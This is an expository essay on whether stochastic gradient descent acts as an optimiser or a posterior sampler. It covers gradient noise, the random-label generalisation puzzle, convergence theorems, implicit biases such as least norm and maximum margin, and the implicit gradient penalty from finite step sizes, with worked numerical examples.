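# Is stochastic gradient descent optimisation, sampling, or both?

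## What stochastic gradient descent does and what has to be explained

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in one variant or another, trains nearly all neural networks. A neural network computes a function of its input, and a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights, determines which function. Training starts from random weights and changes them over many steps. At each step, SGD picks a small random subset of the training data, finds the direction in which changing the weights would reduce the error on that subset fastest, and moves the weights slightly in that direction.

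Textbooks treat SGD as optimisation, a search for weights that make the training loss, the average error on the training data, as low as possible. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016) base their theory of the method on this view in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (2026) also treats SGD as optimisation, but cautions that practical algorithms for neural networks generally reach only approximate local minima, and that the minimum they reach may depend on the algorithm. A second literature describes SGD as sampling. In this view, the weights at the end of training are a random draw from a probability distribution close to a Bayesian posterior, which gives each setting of the weights a probability given the data. Some writers describe SGD as both. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (2025), a survey, calls it an optimisation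 algorithm and a form of approximate Bayesian inference in a single sentence.

Both answers are plausible because the behaviour of SGD depends on its step size. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (Mandt, Hoffman and Blei, 2017) contrasts shrinking steps with constant ones. If the steps shrink on a suitable schedule, a 1951 result of Robbins and Monro guarantees that the procedure reaches an optimum, or a local optimum if the loss has several valleys. If the steps stay the same size, the weights move towards an optimum and then keep fluctuating near it for as long as the run lasts. The share of time they spend in each region settles into a stationary distribution, which further updates leave unchanged. Stopping such a run at an arbitrary late moment therefore draws a sample from that distribution. Most of the dispute is about whether the distribution resembles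 the posterior.

### The update

Write $w_t$ for the list of all weights after $t$ steps, $N$ for the number of training examples and $\ell_i(w)$ for the loss on example $i$. The training loss is the average $L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(w)$. One step of SGD is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i \in S_t} \nabla \ell_i(w_t).$$

Here $S_t$ is the minibatch, a random subset of $B$ training examples used at step $t$. The gradient $\nabla \ell_i(w_t)$ lists the slope of example $i$'s loss with respect to each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, which is why the update has a minus sign. The learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. When the batch contains every example, so that $B = N$, $g_t$ equals $\nabla L(w_t)$ and the procedure is deterministic gradient descent.

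Practitioners nearly always modify this rule. Momentum replaces $g_t$ with a running sum of gradients in which each past gradient is multiplied by $\mu$ at every step. This makes the effective learning rate $\eta/(1-\mu)$, which is ten times $\eta$ at the common setting $\mu = 0.9$. Adam, a popular variant, also keeps a running average of gradients, and it divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradients. Learning-rate decay shrinks $\eta$ during training.

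### Two sources of randomness

Randomness enters a training run through the starting weights, usually drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and through the choice of minibatches. These two sources are easy to confuse, and claims about "sampling" do not all depend on the same source.

Mandt and colleagues' claim is about one long run at a constant learning rate. Minibatch noise keeps moving the weights, and the starting point soon stops mattering within the valley the run has reached. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, make a claim about many separate runs. They trained between $10^4$ and $10^6$ networks per experiment, each from fresh random weights, stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left every training example correctly classified, and counted how often each function appeared. Minibatches also vary between those runs, but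 the claim depends on the spread of starting points. Full-batch gradient descent has no minibatch noise, so it has no stationary distribution of the kind Mandt and colleagues describe, yet a thousand runs of it from random starts could still produce functions with the frequencies of a posterior. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't automatically support the other.

### The gradient noise

The gradient noise is the difference $\xi_t = g_t - \nabla L(w_t)$ between the minibatch gradient and the full one. It averages to zero over the choice of minibatch. Its covariance matrix holds the variance of the noise in each weight on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, how far the noise in one weight goes along with the noise in another. For minibatches chosen with replacement, where the same example may come up twice, Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, give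 the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_t) = \frac{1}{B}\,C(w_t), \qquad C(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla\ell_i(w)\nabla\ell_i(w)^{\top} - \nabla L(w)\nabla L(w)^{\top}.$$

$C(w)$ measures how much the gradient differs from one example to another. The factor $1/B$ comes from averaging, as *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022) sets out. The covariances of independent terms add, so a sum of $B$ of them has $B$ times the covariance of one, and dividing the sum by $B$ divides its covariance by $B^2$. The typical size of the noise, its standard deviation, therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{B}$, so quadrupling the batch size halves it.

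Most training code draws minibatches without replacement. *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Zantedeschi and Muthuraman, 2026) gives the exact covariance for that case, $\frac{1}{B}\left(1 - \frac{B}{N}\right)S_N(w)$, where $S_N$ is the same measure of disagreement with $N-1$ instead of $N$ in the denominator. Suppose a model has one weight and four training examples whose gradients are 1, 3, −2 and 2, so the full gradient is 1. With replacement, the noise has variance 3.5 for single examples and 1.75 for pairs. Without replacement, the variance is about 1.17 for pairs and zero for a batch of all four. When $B$ is a few hundred and $N$ is fifty thousand, the correction is negligible.

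Batch size rescales the noise without changing its shape, as Zantedeschi and Muthuraman stress. The data, the loss and the current weights determine the shape, and they can also reduce the noise to zero. Ziyin and colleagues note that if the loss cannot go below zero and the weights bring the training loss to exactly zero, then each example's loss is at its minimum, each $\nabla\ell_i$ is zero, and $C(w)$ vanishes. This is a difficulty for any account in which noise keeps the weights moving, because overparameterised networks, which have enough weights to fit the training data in many different ways, can get very close to that condition.

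### The posterior, and one draw from it

Bayesian inference starts with a prior $p(w)$, a probability for each setting of the weights before any data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives to the observed data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},$$

where $p(D)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

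Suppose a model has only three possible settings, under which it predicts the label "1" with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. The prior favours the middle setting. We observe two labels, and both are "1".

| Predicted chance of "1" | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.010 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
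| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.160 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

The last column is the average negative logarithm of the predicted probability, which is the cross-entropy loss used to train most classifiers. With that loss the likelihood equals $e^{-N L(w)}$, so the posterior is proportional to $p(w)\,e^{-N L(w)}$. Low training loss therefore goes with high posterior probability, except where the prior offsets it. An optimiser of the loss and a sampler of the posterior end up in much the same places, so telling them apart takes some care.

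An optimiser applied to the table returns the third setting every time and predicts "1" with probability 0.8. A sampler returns the third setting in 54% of runs, the second in 42% and the first in 3%. A full Bayesian prediction averages the three settings' predictions, weighted by the posterior, and gives "1" a probability of 0.65, a value that no single setting produces.

An ordinary training run yields one network, so even if SGD sampled perfectly from the posterior, the run would give a single draw and not the prediction averaged over the posterior, which can be more accurate. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) compares networks trained with Adam, single posterior samples drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (a standard sampling algorithm), and the average over the posterior. For networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and set negative ones to zero, Adam and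 the single sample had similar test error, and both did worse than the average.

The word "posterior" also has more than one meaning in this literature. Mingard and colleagues use a 0–1 likelihood, which is 1 if the function labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. Their posterior is therefore the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data and rescaled to sum to one, so those functions keep the relative probabilities they had under the prior.

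### The puzzle

People care which description is right because of an experiment first reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, and replaced the training labels with random ones, so a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained ordinary image classifiers using SGD with momentum, on the same settings as for the true labels and without weight decay, dropout or other explicit measures against overfitting. Nothing in the random labels carries over to new images, so no method can do better on the test set than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy. Training itself did not stall, though one might have expected it to.

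| Network | Weights | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without retuning. When the experimenters randomised only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew.

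Explicit regularisers helped, but they accounted for little of the good performance on true labels. Adding random cropping and weight decay raised the small Inception network's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

These results count against explanations from classical learning theory, which bounds the gap between training and test error for every function in a class at once. The bound is useful only if the class is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, so it gives no useful guarantee for a class that can memorise 50,000 random labels. Guarantees that depend only on the algorithm and ignore the labels also fail, because the same algorithm generalised when trained on the true labels and could not when trained on random ones.

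Low training loss also does not distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that linear models with at least as many weights as examples typically have infinitely many exact fits, and that one can construct a bad one by also fitting random labels on the test inputs. A network with spare capacity can presumably fit every true training label and do no better than chance on other inputs. SGD on real labels does not end up at such weights, so something beyond low training loss selects the solution.

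The effect does not require a deep network. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reproduced it with logistic regression, a linear classifier, on 800 images of handwritten zeros and ones. With weak regularisation, the 785-parameter model memorised random labels perfectly, yet generalised well when trained on the correct labels.

Zhang and colleagues republished the work in 2021 as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, and the puzzle remains. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, review the current explanations and find that most argue that training tends to select simple functions among those that fit, and that simple functions generalise. They object to the second step because classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class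 of functions, and no such theorem covers the simplicity of an individual function. The step therefore relies on an unstated assumption about the data. A complete answer needs to explain which solution training selects and why that solution suits real data.

The two descriptions of SGD differ mainly in how they explain why it favours some solutions over others. If SGD is an optimiser, the preference may come from the path it takes as it reduces the loss, an effect known as implicit regularisation. If it is a sampler, the preference comes from the posterior, and the path matters only insofar as it leads to the right distribution.

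### Two tests

An optimiser is judged by the value its output attains on an objective. One output is enough for this test, and two outputs with equal loss score equally, even if they behave differently on new data. Judging a sampler means checking whether its outputs follow a target distribution, which requires many outputs, either from separate runs or from widely spaced moments of one long run. It also requires a measure of mismatch such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions coincide. Mandt and colleagues minimise this divergence when they tune SGD to approximate a posterior. Every randomised algorithm samples from its own output distribution, so calling SGD a sampler is informative only if the target distribution is specified in advance and independently of the procedure.

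In the three-setting model, a procedure that always returns the third setting is a perfect optimiser but fails as a sampler. An exact sampler has an average training loss of 0.47, about twice the minimum, so it is a poor optimiser. Under the 0–1 likelihood, however, an exact sampler passes both tests, because every draw from the posterior classifies the whole training set correctly and so minimises training error. Whether a procedure passes the sampling test then depends only on how often it returns each of the functions that fit the training set.

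## Optimisation and the choice among minimisers

SGD counts as an optimiser if it brings the training loss close to its minimum. Theorems show that it does this for losses with a single valley, but they show much less for deep networks, where the claim relies on experiments.

### What convergence theory proves

The oldest theorem comes from experimental statistics. In *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, Robbins and Monro (1951) sought the treatment level at which the average response equals a chosen target, using only noisy responses from individual trials. Their rule raises the level after a response below the target and lowers it after one above, by a step size times the response's distance from the target. They proved that the expected squared distance to the right level tends to zero if the responses are bounded, the average response never falls as the level rises and has a positive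 slope at the right level, and the step sizes shrink like $1/n$.

SGD on a single weight is the same procedure, with the slope of the loss as the response and zero as the chosen value. A slope that never falls means that the loss is convex, with no separate valleys. The original theorem therefore covers one weight and one valley, which is a long way from a neural network. Bottou and colleagues give the modern form of the step-size conditions:

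$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\eta_t^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the weights move as far as necessary, and the second keeps the total variance from the noise finite. Step sizes of $1/t$ meet both. Step sizes of $1/t^2$ fail the first, so a run can stall before it reaches the minimum, and constant step sizes fail the second.

With constant steps the loss stops improving at some height above the minimum. Suppose that the curvature of the loss lies between $a > 0$ and $b$ everywhere, and that the gradient noise of a single example has variance at most $\sigma^2$. In the long run, by a theorem that Bottou and colleagues prove, the expected training loss exceeds its minimum by at most

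$$\frac{\eta\, b\, \sigma^2}{2aB}.$$

Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch size halves this bound. A smaller learning rate also slows the approach, so each halving takes about twice as many steps as the one before. Repeatedly halving the learning rate therefore shrinks the gap at a rate of $1/t$.

A model with one weight and two training examples shows where the residual comes from. Let the two losses be $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$. Their average is lowest at $w = 0$, but the two gradients there are $-1$ and $+1$, so an update on either example moves the weight away. The weight fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.07 at a learning rate of 0.01.

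If the second loss is instead $2(w-1)^2$, both examples have their minimum at $w = 1$. An update on the first example multiplies the distance to 1 by $1-\eta$, and an update on the second multiplies it by $1-4\eta$. At a learning rate of 0.1 those factors are 0.9 and 0.6, so the weight converges to 1 even though the learning rate stays constant. This is the interpolation case, in which one setting of the weights minimises the loss on every example. Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017) proved in *The Power of Interpolation* that, in this case, SGD with a suitable constant learning rate converges exponentially fast at any batch size for convex losses with positive curvature. They trace the phenomenon back to Kaczmarz's 1937 method for solving linear equations. They also found that beyond a critical batch size, typically small and nearly independent of dataset size, a minibatch step makes almost as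 much progress as a step on all the data.

Once an interpolating run has converged, stopping it at different late moments gives the same weights, so one long run no longer works as a sampler. This holds only if the weights fit every training example exactly. If the same input occurs with two different labels, no weights fit both and the gradient noise persists. Cross-entropy is an intermediate case because it never reaches zero at finite weights, so the noise fades but doesn't vanish.

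Deep networks have losses with many valleys, so the guarantees concern the gradient rather than the loss. Bottou and colleagues show that with steps that satisfy the two conditions above, the expected size of the gradient gets arbitrarily close to zero. With constant steps, the average squared gradient over the run falls to at most $\eta b\sigma^2/B$. The training loss can still be high when the gradient is small, since the gradient also vanishes at poor local minima and at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Experiments show that SGD does reach low training loss in large networks. The random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues are strong evidence for this, because the networks fitted even labels with no pattern.

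### The argument from many minimisers

"SGD minimises the training loss" is therefore close to true in practice, but many writers consider it incomplete because solutions with equally low loss can generalise well or badly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues say in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) that most of the many global minima would generalise badly, but that the algorithm leads to one that generalises well.

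The choice among minima matters only if they give different predictions for new inputs. Different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but leaves every prediction unchanged. In linear regression with $d$ weights and $N < d$ examples, however, minima can differ in their predictions. The weights can move in at least $d - N$ independent directions without changing any training prediction, but moving along one of those directions changes the predictions for other inputs.

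With cross-entropy loss, SGD does not strictly choose among minimisers when a linear classifier can label every training example correctly. Once it does so, doubling its weights lowers the loss further, so no finite weights attain the minimum. SGD can only approach zero loss as the weights grow. Many directions of growth drive the loss to zero, so minimising the loss does not by itself determine which direction the weights take.

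The claim that most minima generalise badly is harder to defend, and "most" has no meaning without a way of measuring sets of weights. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposing volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill most of the volume. The argument needs only some bad minima, such as those that Zhang and colleagues describe, but this weaker version doesn't show that gradient descent explains why training finds good ones. If good minima fill nearly all of the volume, almost any procedure that fits the data would find one, and the architecture would explain the generalisation. To show that gradient descent contributes something, one has to identify which minima it tends to reach over others.

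### Least norm in linear regression

The simplest such preference appears in a model with two weights, which predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. With one training example, whose input is $(1, 1)$ and target is 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits the example exactly, including $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(2, -1)$. For the new input $(1, 0)$, these three pairs predict 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively.

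Both weights have the same gradient, $w_1 + w_2 - 1$, so every update changes them by the same amount and their difference stays constant. Starting from $(0, 0)$ with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to $(0.1, 0.1)$, then $(0.18, 0.18)$, then $(0.244, 0.244)$, and converges to $(0.5, 0.5)$. Although the loss has no term for length, this is the exact fit closest to zero, with a squared length of 0.5, compared with 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 5 for $(2, -1)$.

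The same holds for all linear regression with squared loss. The gradient on example $i$ is the prediction error times the input $x_i$, so each update adds multiples of training inputs to the weights. If the weights start at zero, they therefore remain a linear combination of training inputs. Let $w^*$ be an exact fit of that form and $w'$ any other exact fit. Both give the same predictions on every training input, so their difference is perpendicular to every training input and hence to $w^*$. By Pythagoras, $\|w'\|^2 = \|w^*\|^2 + \|w' - w^*\|^2$, so $w^*$ has the smaller norm.

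Minibatches make no difference to this argument. Ma and colleagues prove that an SGD update leaves unchanged the part of the weights that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, whichever examples the minibatch contains. Soudry and colleagues note that momentum doesn't change the result either. The starting point does matter, because the perpendicular part keeps its initial value, so a run that starts away from zero converges to the exact fit nearest to its start.

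Whether the shortest fit predicts well depends on the data. If the true weights in the example are $(1, 0)$, gradient descent predicts 0.5 for the input $(1, 0)$ when the answer is 1. The shortest fit also depends on the units of measurement. Recording the second feature in units half as large doubles its values, which changes the training input to $(1, 2)$ and the constraint to $w_1 + 2w_2 = 1$. Gradient descent from zero now reaches $(0.2, 0.4)$, and the prediction for $(1, 0)$ drops from 0.5 to 0.2, although the data contain the same information.

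Two optimisers can also return different functions from the same loss, data and starting point. In this rescaled example, Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which cancels the factor of 2 between the two gradients, so both weights move by equal amounts. If the run converges, it does so at $(1/3, 1/3)$. That fit is slightly longer than $(0.2, 0.4)$, but its largest weight is the smallest of any exact fit.

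### Maximum margin in classification

For classifiers trained with cross-entropy the weights grow without limit, so no least-norm solution can be the endpoint. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues identifies the direction in which the weights grow. It applies to a linear classifier on linearly separable data, which means that some weights classify every training example correctly. With labels $y_i = \pm 1$, full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss from any starting point, with a constant and small enough learning rate, satisfies

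$$w_t = \hat{w}\log t + \rho_t, \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_i\, w^{\top}x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $\rho_t$ remains bounded for almost every dataset. The vector $\hat{w}$ is the solution of the support vector machine, an older classifier designed to maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. As $t$ grows, $\hat{w}\log t$ swamps the bounded remainder, and the classifier that gradient descent produces approaches the one with the maximum margin.

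This happens because the loss has an exponential tail. An example that the classifier labels correctly with a score of $s$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-s}$. If one example has a score of 5 and another a score of 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much per unit of input. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary provide nearly all of the gradient, so the weights become a combination of those examples, as in a support vector machine.

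Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The training loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the current direction and the maximum-margin one falls only like $1/\log t$. Between step 100 and step 10,000, the loss shrinks by a factor of about 100 and that distance by a factor of about two. The margin can therefore keep improving long after the training loss has become tiny.

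Soudry and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using SGD with momentum and a constant learning rate:

| Passes through the data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

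The weights roughly doubled in length between pass 50 and pass 4,000, as did the logarithm of the number of passes. The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell. The theory predicts this too, because longer weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining mistakes, which increases the loss on them. The match is suggestive, although the theorem does not cover this network. The theory also accounts for only a small part of the good performance. The error fell by 3.3 percentage points up to pass 400, when the network still misclassified a few training images, and by only 0.2 points over the next 3,600 passes.

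By the theorem, the limiting direction does not depend on the starting point, so runs of linear classification from different random starts all approach the same classifier. In the limit, their outputs have no spread for the sampling view to describe as a posterior. Real runs stop well before the limit, however, and because convergence is as slow as $1/\log t$, the starting point affects the classifier for a long time.

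### Low rank in matrix factorisation

The hidden criterion is more doubtful when the model has several layers, even if they are all linear. Alexander and colleagues study matrix sensing, the task of recovering an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries, as in filling in missing film ratings. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that few of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches its principal directions) differ from zero. Matrix factorisation writes the unknown matrix as a product of several weight matrices and trains them by gradient descent. The weight matrices are wide enough for their product to have any rank, so the loss does not favour low rank, but gradient descent from small starting weights tends towards it.

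A single singular value $\sigma$ shows the mechanism. Write it as a product of $N$ equal factors and let $f(\sigma)$ be the loss. For very small steps, gradient descent on the factors changes $\sigma$ at the rate

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = -N\,\sigma^{\,2-2/N} f'(\sigma).$$

With one factor, the power of $\sigma$ disappears. With two or more, a singular value near zero barely moves, and it speeds up as it grows. For example, with two factors and squared loss, if two singular values start at 0.001 and have targets of 2 and 1, the second is only 0.04 when the first reaches 1. If the data can be fitted without the second, training ends before it grows, and the result has lower rank. This effect requires small starting weights. If both singular values start at 0.1, the second is already 0.33 when the first reaches 1.

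According to Soudry and colleagues, Gunasekar and colleagues proposed a least-norm criterion for this tendency in 2017. They conjectured that gradient descent on two factors finds the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, as the starting weights and step size approach zero. Arora, Cohen and colleagues disputed this in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They derived a growth law of the kind above for whole matrices, reported that deeper factorisations favour low rank more strongly, and argued that no norm penalty captures this preference.

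Low rank and small norm can conflict, as in a two-by-two matrix with an unknown upper left entry $x$, off-diagonal entries of 1 and a lower right entry of 0. Its singular values multiply to 1 and add up to $\sqrt{x^2+4}$. The nuclear norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where both singular values equal 1 and the matrix is as far from rank one as possible. As $x$ grows, one singular value shrinks towards zero and the matrix gets closer to rank one relative to its size, but every norm of it grows without limit. A preference for low rank therefore favours large $x$, which a norm penalty discourages.

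The loss function matters too. Soudry and colleagues describe later work that uses exponential loss instead of squared loss and, under some further assumptions, links the limiting direction to a maximum margin measured by the nuclear norm, regardless of the starting point.

### Deep non-linear networks and Adam

Gradient descent on deep linear networks with exponential loss also leads to the ordinary maximum-margin classifier, according to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018). The main results for non-linear networks concern homogeneous ones, in which multiplying all the weights by $z$ multiplies the output by $z^L$. A ReLU network with $L$ layers and no bias terms has this property.

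*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) summarises earlier results for gradient descent on these networks. Lyu and Li showed in 2019 that every limiting direction of the weights is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, and Ji and Telgarsky showed in 2020 that the direction converges for a broad class of these networks. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum, much as a point of zero gradient does for an unconstrained loss. Only the maximum-margin classifier satisfies these conditions in a linear model, but many directions may satisfy them in a deep network, and some of those may have poor margins. Lyu and Li's theorem therefore narrows the possible outcomes for a deep network but does not determine which one occurs.

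Practitioners train most large models with Adam or a related optimiser, so results about gradient descent may not apply to them. Gronich and Vardi extended the margin results to Adam on homogeneous networks with smooth activations. If the learning rate decays fast enough, Adam's limiting direction is a KKT point of a margin problem that measures weights by their largest entry instead of their length. This agrees with the two-weight example, where Adam reached the fit whose largest weight was smallest. For Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the singular values of each update matrix, the margin problem measures weights by the largest singular value of any weight matrix. The proofs assume that the direction of the weights converges and treat training as a continuous flow that runs forever.

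The requirement of fast decay matters. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, studied learning rates proportional to $t^{\alpha}$ and found that the outcome depends on $\alpha$ and the depth $L$. For three layers, a rate that decays faster than $t^{-2/3}$ gives the largest-entry margin, but a rate that decays more slowly than $t^{-1/6}$, or stays constant, gives no such result. They proved that in the slower range no non-constant function of the weights describes Adam's preference in linear networks with one unit per layer, and that no non-trivial convex function does so for wider linear networks. On a fixed dataset, changing only the starting weights moves the limiting direction continuously.

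They trace this to Adam's running average of squared gradients. Late in training, the gradients shrink so fast that the ratios between the entries in this average settle at values that depend on the earlier part of the run. From then on, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a fixed rescaling of each weight. Each run approaches a KKT point of a margin problem, but the run's history determines how that problem weights the parameters.

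Adam also adds a small constant to its divisor to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi set this constant to zero because it is usually negligible in practice. Earlier analyses kept it and obtained the same margin as for gradient descent, since the constant eventually dominates the divisor as the gradients vanish. The limit of infinite training therefore depends on a constant that hardly affects a real run, which is a reason for caution about applying any of these limits to networks trained for a finite time.

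### Whether an unwritten criterion makes it optimisation

On the two-weight model, gradient descent from zero finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data exactly. Nobody wrote the preference for short vectors into the code, but the optimiser's test requires only an objective and an output that scores well on it, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ attains the best possible score. It seems reasonable to call this optimisation with two criteria, exact fit first and then shortness.

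The criterion must be fixed before the run, just as a sampler's target distribution must be. Otherwise any procedure would count as optimisation, because it minimises the distance to whatever it returns. The definition in *Watch Your Step* imposes this restriction by requiring a single function of the weights that works for every dataset and every starting point. Maximum margin in linear classification meets this requirement. Least norm meets it only for runs that start at zero. For other starts, the criterion is the distance from the start, which one can still write down in advance. Adam with a constant learning rate on the deep linear networks above fails the requirement. Squared-loss regression with ReLU networks is another difficult case, for which Gronich and Vardi cite a 2021 impossibility result by Vardi and Shamir for gradient descent with infinitesimal steps.

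An explicit criterion for which minimiser training reaches lets one compute the result without simulating training. For example, any solver for support vector machines gives the classifier that gradient descent approaches. One can also use the criterion to prove results about generalisation. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) bounds the test error of the maximum-margin classifier when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are examples. The bound also applies to logistic regression trained by gradient descent, because this training approaches the same classifier.

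Without a criterion, these shortcuts are unavailable. SGD still lowers the training loss, so it is still an optimiser of that loss, but explaining which fit it finds requires following its path from a particular starting point. SGD may also count as sampling in the sense that concerns many separate runs. If the outcome depends on the starting point, random starting points produce a distribution of outcomes, and experiments can test whether that distribution resembles a posterior.

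## The penalty added by finite steps and minibatches

The preferences for short weight vectors and wide margins arise even in full-batch gradient descent with very small steps. In practice, larger steps and smaller batches often improve test accuracy, and convergence theory doesn't explain why. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith, Dherin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the learning rate with the best test accuracy is often larger than the one with the lowest training loss. Step size and batch size must therefore affect which solution SGD reaches. When the steps are small enough, this effect is approximately a penalty on the size of the gradient.

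### Finite steps

As the learning rate tends to zero, gradient descent traces a smooth path called gradient flow, along which the weights obey $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ corresponds to following the flow for a time $\eta$. The step goes in a straight line, while the flow turns as the gradient changes, so the two end at slightly different points. Backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations, is a way to look for a second loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that gradient descent visits.

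Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, found this loss to first order in $\eta$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Following the original flow for a time $\eta$ gives

$$w(\eta) = w - \eta\nabla L + \frac{\eta^2}{2}H\nabla L + O(\eta^3).$$

A step of gradient descent consists of the first two terms only, so the altered flow has to cancel the third. Adding a correction $\eta f$ to the flow's velocity moves the weights by a further $\eta^2 f$ over the same time, which means that $f$ must be $-\tfrac12 H\nabla L$. The gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, so $f = -\tfrac14\nabla\|\nabla L\|^2$, and the corrected flow descends the loss

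$$\tilde{L}(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\|\nabla L(w)\|^2.$$

One step of gradient descent differs from this flow by an amount of order $\eta^3$, compared with $\eta^2$ for the original flow.

We can check the penalty directly on the loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$, which has a single weight $\theta$. The gradient is $\lambda\theta$, so a step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$, which is 0.8 when $\eta\lambda = 0.2$. Plain gradient flow multiplies it by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.819. The penalty adds $\eta\lambda^2\theta^2/4$ to the loss, which multiplies the rate of descent by $1+\eta\lambda/2$. The corrected flow therefore multiplies $\theta$ by $e^{-0.22}$, or 0.8025, which removes most of the error.

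The code does not compute this penalty, which exists only relative to gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an experiment to recover the penalty's coefficient from a single full-batch step. The experiment compares the step with an accurate solution of the flow, because the step is identical to $-\eta\nabla L$ and comparing those two would show no difference.

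The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the global minima and can only affect which one gradient descent reaches. In linear regression it doesn't affect that either, because its gradient, like that of the loss, is a combination of training inputs. A run that starts from zero therefore still ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm.

A model that multiplies two weights behaves differently. Suppose it predicts $abx$, and the only training example has input 1 and target 1, so every pair with $ab = 1$ fits exactly. Gradient flow keeps $a^2 - b^2$ constant, so from $(2, 1)$ it ends near $(1.82, 0.55)$, at a squared length of 3.61. Each step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2 - b^2$ by $1-\eta^2r^2$, where $r$ is the prediction error. From the same start, with a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent ends near $(1.79, 0.56)$, at a squared length of 3.51, slightly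 closer to the shortest fit, $(1, 1)$. Barrett and Dherin simulated this kind of model and also found that larger learning rates led to shorter fits. Finite steps therefore affect which minimum training reaches, but all of these minima compute the same function, so the example doesn't show that finite steps improve predictions.

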